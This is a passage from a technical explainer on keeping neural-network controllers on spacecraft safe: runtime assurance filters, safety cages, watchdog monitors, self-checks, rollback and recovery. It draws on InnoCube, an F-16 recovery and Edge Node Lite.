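An hour before the flyby is too late to get a reply from Earth, so the team must have approved the switch in advance. After the six-week check, the team should allow no changes except repairs, because every change would need another check and fewer contacts would remain to run it.

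Shorter monthly checks of the files are still worthwhile during the journey. They keep errors from building up in storage and show the team how often faults occur, so it can replace the rate it guessed before launch. Far from the Sun, the probe may not have enough power to run the AI computer, the heaters and the radio together. If so, it can run the check between contacts, save the results and switch the computer off before transmitting them.

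## Monitoring between checks and recovering from a failed one

An attitude controller that passes a self-check could still point a camera at the Sun an hour later, days before the next check. Two other kinds of software protect the spacecraft between checks. A watchdog estimates how well the model is performing and raises an alarm if it predicts a problem. Runtime assurance, which includes guardrails and the safety cages that ECSS recommends, blocks or replaces commands that would break fixed limits.

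Runtime assurance has already saved at least one pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a tight turn and the jet dived from more than 17,000 feet. An automatic system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without identifying why the commands were bad, which also makes the method attractive for neural networks.

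### Keeping a camera away from the Sun

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera with a 60-degree field of view that must point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun. The Sun enters the picture at 30 degrees from the centre, and the other 10 degrees are a buffer.

A rule based only on the current angle would act too late, because a spacecraft takes time to stop turning. If the wheels can slow a turn by 0.05 degrees per second every second, a spacecraft turning at ω degrees per second needs ω²/0.1 degrees to stop. At 1 degree per second, that is 10 degrees. A spacecraft 45 degrees from the Sun and turning towards it at that speed is still within the 40-degree limit, but even with full braking it will stop 35 degrees from the Sun. The software therefore has to keep the spacecraft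 in a smaller "safe set" of states from which it can stay within the limit. At an angle of θ degrees from the Sun, the fastest safe turn towards it is √(0.1(θ − 40)) degrees per second.

| Angle from the Sun | Fastest safe turn towards it |
|---|---|
| 50° | 1.00° per second |
| 44° | 0.63° per second |
| 41° | 0.32° per second |
| 40° | 0 |

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the basic rule for a switching design, which is to predict the next state under the network's command, pass the command on if that state is safe, and otherwise use the command from a simpler backup controller. If the camera is 44 degrees from the Sun and the network requests a turn towards it at 0.8 degrees per second, this design would reject the command and hand control to the backup, which might turn the camera away.

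The designer also has to decide when the network gets control back. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a release condition is met, such as a command from Earth. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the spacecraft is safe again. If the network then repeats its request, control could switch between the two every few seconds.

A filtering design would change the command as little as possible, here from 0.8 to 0.63 degrees per second, and leave any sideways motion alone, so the spacecraft can carry on with its task. McQuinn and colleagues' filter also enforces limits on temperature, battery charge, turning speed, wheel speed and antenna direction. Of all the commands that satisfy every limit, it picks the one closest to the request.

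*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours switching for computers with little processing power. One drawback it lists for the alternatives is chattering, in which a filter's commands flip rapidly back and forth. But a switching rule can be too cautious and take over when there is no danger.

#### When the limits conflict

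Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. In such cases, McQuinn and colleagues allow one chosen limit to be violated. In one simulated run, they relaxed the antenna limit, and the antenna temporarily pointed too far from Earth. When they repeated the run with the Sun limit relaxed instead, the antenna stayed within its limit, but the camera pointed too close to the Sun. The mission team should choose which limit to relax before launch, when it can weigh a missed contact against a damaged camera.

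Out of 5,000 simulated runs, 84 broke at least one limit, not counting the antenna's. The Sun limit was broken most often, in 43 runs. Failures were more common when the wheels started near their top speed. The simulation had no measurement errors or outside disturbances. No controller was giving commands either, so the runs show how well the filter protects a drifting spacecraft but not how well it restrains a bad network.

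If the filter could not find a solution, the simulation passed the original command to the spacecraft. A flight design should send a backup command instead, since the filter is most likely to fail when the spacecraft is already in difficulty.

Runtime assurance also depends on the spacecraft behaving as the software predicts. On the German satellite InnoCube, the reaction wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. A spacecraft turning at 1 degree per second would rotate 20 degrees in that time, twice McQuinn and colleagues' 10-degree buffer. A backup that needs the wheels should therefore keep them running.

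### InnoCube's safety cage

The InnoCube satellite made the first successful test of a neural network as an attitude controller in orbit on 30 October 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes InnoCube's safety cage, which follows the ECSS handbook's advice. The cage runs separately from the controller and monitors sensors, wheel speeds and the satellite's rotation. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, or breaks another limit, the cage switches the network off and sends no further commands to the wheels. Operators must then reset the system. They also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

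Doing nothing is a safe response on InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all its long sides and generates power even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side would need a backup controller to point them towards the Sun.

The cage never intervened in flight, so there is no flight evidence that it would stop a bad manoeuvre. Operators can change its limits by command, so they could test it by setting the rotation limit to 3 degrees per second, ordering an ordinary turn at 5, and confirming that the cage switches the network off.

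Filters have been used less in flight. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) designed filters for a spacecraft that captures a tumbling object, including limits on where the spacecraft points, but tested them only in simulation.

### A watchdog on flight data

In a 2026 paper on testing spacecraft autonomy, Hobbs and colleagues report how a watchdog performed on data from orbit. Their neural network chose where a small satellite should point, and a conventional attitude system turned it. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. In the satellite's orbiting frame of reference, the Sun moves almost 4 degrees a minute, so it can drift towards the assigned direction during a test.

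Besides running simulations and testing the processor and hardware, the team stress-tested the controller with software that searches for conditions that make it fail. After the flight, they repeated the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting position. The simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the real one, with the largest differences just after big turns.

In orbit, the network met the Sun limit throughout the test. About 1,250 seconds in, it broke the pointing requirement by turning the sensor away from the approaching Sun. This may have been the right response, because if the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the assigned direction, no controller can keep the sensor both within 30 degrees of that direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

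The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that uses the values in the network's middle layers to estimate the probability that the network will meet both requirements. The team fitted it on the ground using simulations. It also gives an outlier score that rises when the situation is unlike those simulations. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the network failed the pointing requirement. The outlier score stayed low, so the flight conditions were similar to the simulated ones.

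Six minutes would be long enough to choose another target or prepare a backup controller. But the usable warning could be shorter, because an alarm would come only once the prediction fell below some threshold. We can also learn very little from one correct warning about how often BetterNet would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The Sun's path is known in advance, so simple geometry could have predicted this conflict too. A failure that geometry cannot predict, such as a sticking wheel, would be a harder test.

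In July, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced what appears to be the same flight. It says the watchdog and guardrails ran in shadow mode, so neither could intervene. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results to a later paper.

### What to recheck when the weights change

Hobbs and colleagues point out in their 2021 tutorial that engineers don't need to verify runtime assurance again after changing the main controller. The Sun limit and the braking calculation stay the same regardless of which network generates the turn command. This is a great advantage for a model that receives updates or trains on board.

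A new network may still trigger the cage more often. InnoCube's first network was trained with no limit on turning speed, and operators introduced a limit of 20 degrees per second only after launch. The network could have exceeded that limit on a long turn, which would have shut down the controller. Djebko and colleagues therefore retrained it with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second.

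BetterNet's case is different, judging from how it works. Suppose one number in the network's middle layer is usually high when the Sun is close, and BetterNet treats a high value as a warning. After retraining, that number may represent something else, and the warning would be meaningless even if the new network flew the spacecraft perfectly. If only the last layer changes, the numbers in earlier layers keep their meaning, but the network may respond to them differently, so they may no longer indicate performance as they did before. An update package should therefore include a watchdog fitted to the new weights, and the team should test the two together on cases where the new network fails and cases where it succeeds.

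### Responding to a failed check

When a self-check fails, the satellite should first suspend any action it cannot undo. For the imaginary mission's cloud filter, this means keeping the pictures it would have deleted. If the filter rejects 300 pictures a day at 2.1 megabytes each, keeping them takes 630 megabytes a day, so 20 gigabytes of spare storage would last about a month. An attitude controller should hand over to a conventional controller at once, because another wrong rotation could end the mission.

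#### Repeating the check

With a check every 2.8 days, the mission runs about 130 checks a year. If a healthy filter fails 1% of them because of an unlucky choice of pictures, about 1.3 checks a year will fail falsely. Real faults begin about 3.7 times a year, so if the checks detect them all, roughly a quarter of failed checks will be false alarms.

After a failed check, the satellite should repeat the check in two ways. If the computer gives different answers when it runs the same pictures again, the cause is probably a temporary error. Running different pictures shows whether the first set was unlucky. A pass on the second set does not cancel the first result, because a real fault may affect only some scenes. The satellite should therefore combine the two results or treat the matter as undecided until people have looked at the pictures it failed on.

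Sensors can cause false alarms too. One of InnoCube's wheel-speed readings jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm) although the wheel's speed had not changed. The cage's limit for that wheel was 700 rpm, so a similar jump at 600 rpm could have shut down a healthy controller. Requiring three bad readings in a row would prevent this, but at one reading a second it would delay a real shutdown by two seconds. A satellite spinning at 20 degrees per second would turn another 40 degrees in that time.

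#### Separating hardware faults from model faults

The satellite can narrow down the cause by comparing the results of different layers of the check.

| Result | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in memory do not match their checksum | Flipped bits in memory | Reload the file |
| The file on the drive does not match either | Damaged storage | Restore a second copy |
| The files are intact but known answers are wrong, including the old model's | Processor or program | Restart; if that fails, use another processor |
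| Known answers are right, but scores on stored pictures fell after an update or training | Model | Roll back |
| Scores on stored pictures are steady, but scores on new labelled pictures fell | Camera or scenery | Keep deletion suspended and retrain |

Running the old model after a failed check helps find the cause because it uses the same processor with different weights. If both models give wrong answers on inputs whose correct answers are known, the new weights are unlikely to be the cause. The processor may still be at fault if only the new model fails, since a broken circuit may affect only one set of weights.

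Neither a watchdog's warning nor a drift alarm is enough to justify a rollback. In Hobbs and colleagues' flight, the problem came from the Sun's position, so returning to an older network would not have fixed it.

#### Reducing authority

A model that fails a check need not lose all its authority. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose introducing a satellite controller in steps. It first runs on board without power to command, then recommends actions for people to approve one at a time, and finally acts alone within types of action that people have approved in advance. They had demonstrated only the steps before the controller receives any authority.

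The same ladder can work in reverse. A cloud filter that fails on snow could still delete pictures over the tropics but only mark them elsewhere. If nobody knows why it failed, the filter should return to shadow mode, where it still produces evidence. The satellite may move a model down the ladder by itself, but only people on Earth should move it back up. Otherwise the model could regain its authority each time an intermittent fault disappears.

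#### Rolling back

A rollback has to restore the old model's settings and program version along with its weights. Otherwise, it could depend on an altered setting, as Hitomi's safe mode did.

The old model may also no longer suit the spacecraft. A filter from two years ago was not trained on recent pictures from the ageing camera, and an old controller may rely on a wheel that has since failed. InnoCube can store several networks, each about 105 kilobytes, and operators can select one by command. Going back to the first network would restore a controller that was not trained with the current speed limit.

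The satellite should therefore test the restored version before giving it any authority. It can run the old model's known-answer tests, then try the model on the newest labelled pictures, and require the same minimum scores as for an update. If the model is a controller, the team should test it in a simulation of the spacecraft in its present condition. Doing some of this in advance saves time. Running ten known-answer tests on the old model adds 15 seconds to a routine check and would reveal a damaged backup before anyone needed it.

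If no stored model passes, the satellite could, as a last resort, use a method without machine learning, such as sending a random selection of pictures or applying a simple brightness rule. Such a fallback can perform worse and still be good enough, as InnoCube's conventional controller did. It settled to within 1 degree of the target in only five of 13 manoeuvres, while the neural network did so in all 13. But it settled to within 2 degrees every time, and the satellite's most demanding original task needed to be accurate only to within 17 degrees.

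#### Reporting to Earth

The first report can contain just the name of the failed test, the model's version and checksum, the temperature and supply voltage, and what the satellite did in response. This fits in a few hundred bytes, so even SpIRIT's slow downlink could carry it at the next contact. Failed pictures and full logs can follow. The satellite should save all this before it restarts or rolls back.

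#### Repeated restarts

A permanent fault may come back after every restart. If a computer takes a minute to start, then freezes, and an automatic timer resets it ten seconds later, it will restart more than 1,200 times a day. It may never stay on long enough to receive a repair.

A limit of three restarts, after which the AI stays off, works only if the software keeps the count in memory that survives a loss of power. The count should return to zero only after a long period of normal operation, such as a full day, because a model that runs for an hour before each crash would otherwise never reach the limit. The second restart could load the older model.

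### Edge Node Lite's safeguards

Edge Node Lite is a good example of layered recovery because its designers assumed that experimental software would fail. Lupu and colleagues describe safeguards on the AI computer, the separate flight computer and the power system.

| Problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An experiment runs too long | The flight computer controls the payload's power and typically leaves it on for less than an hour |
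| The AI computer will not start | A small separate processor controls its power and can still send basic data |
| A program overloads the AI computer | Two processor cores are reserved for commands from the rest of the satellite |
| The AI computer's files become unusable | The small processor can trigger a return to a snapshot of the file system from launch |
| The flight computer freezes | A hardware timer restarts it |
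| An update to the flight software fails | The next start returns to the golden image |
| The battery runs low or the electronics overheat | Safe mode turns off the payload and the command scheduler |

After every power reset, the flight computer starts from its golden image, the read-only copy of its basic software. Updates go into a second image, so a bad update cannot destroy the version the satellite needs for recovery. The antennas work in almost any orientation, so a pointing failure should not cut off contact as it did on Viking and Mars Global Surveyor.

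The hardware timer is also called a watchdog, but it is much simpler than BetterNet. The flight computer's lowest-priority task has to reset the timer at least once every ten seconds. If more urgent tasks use all the processor's time, the timer isn't reset and the computer restarts. This timer could miss a deadlock like Remote Agent's. The two stuck threads were waiting and used no processor time, so the low-priority task would have kept running and resetting the timer. Catching that fault requires a second timer that the program itself has to reset as it makes progress.

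None of these safeguards examines the model's answers. If the Moon-tracking model failed a self-check, the conventional attitude system could take over pointing while operators loaded an earlier set of trained weights. They should use the launch snapshot only if the files were beyond repair, because it predates the model's first training on pictures of the Moon. Restoring it would give them a working computer, but they would have to train the model again to find the Moon, and might first have to replace the training pictures and labels if the reset had removed them.

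The snapshot is also on the same drive as the files it protects, so it would be lost if the drive failed. The flight computer's golden image would still start, but it does not contain the AI model. A copy of the last tested weights, at 6.5 megabytes, might fit in the flight computer's memory. The satellite could then restore the weights to a replacement drive or run them from working memory without waiting for a new upload.
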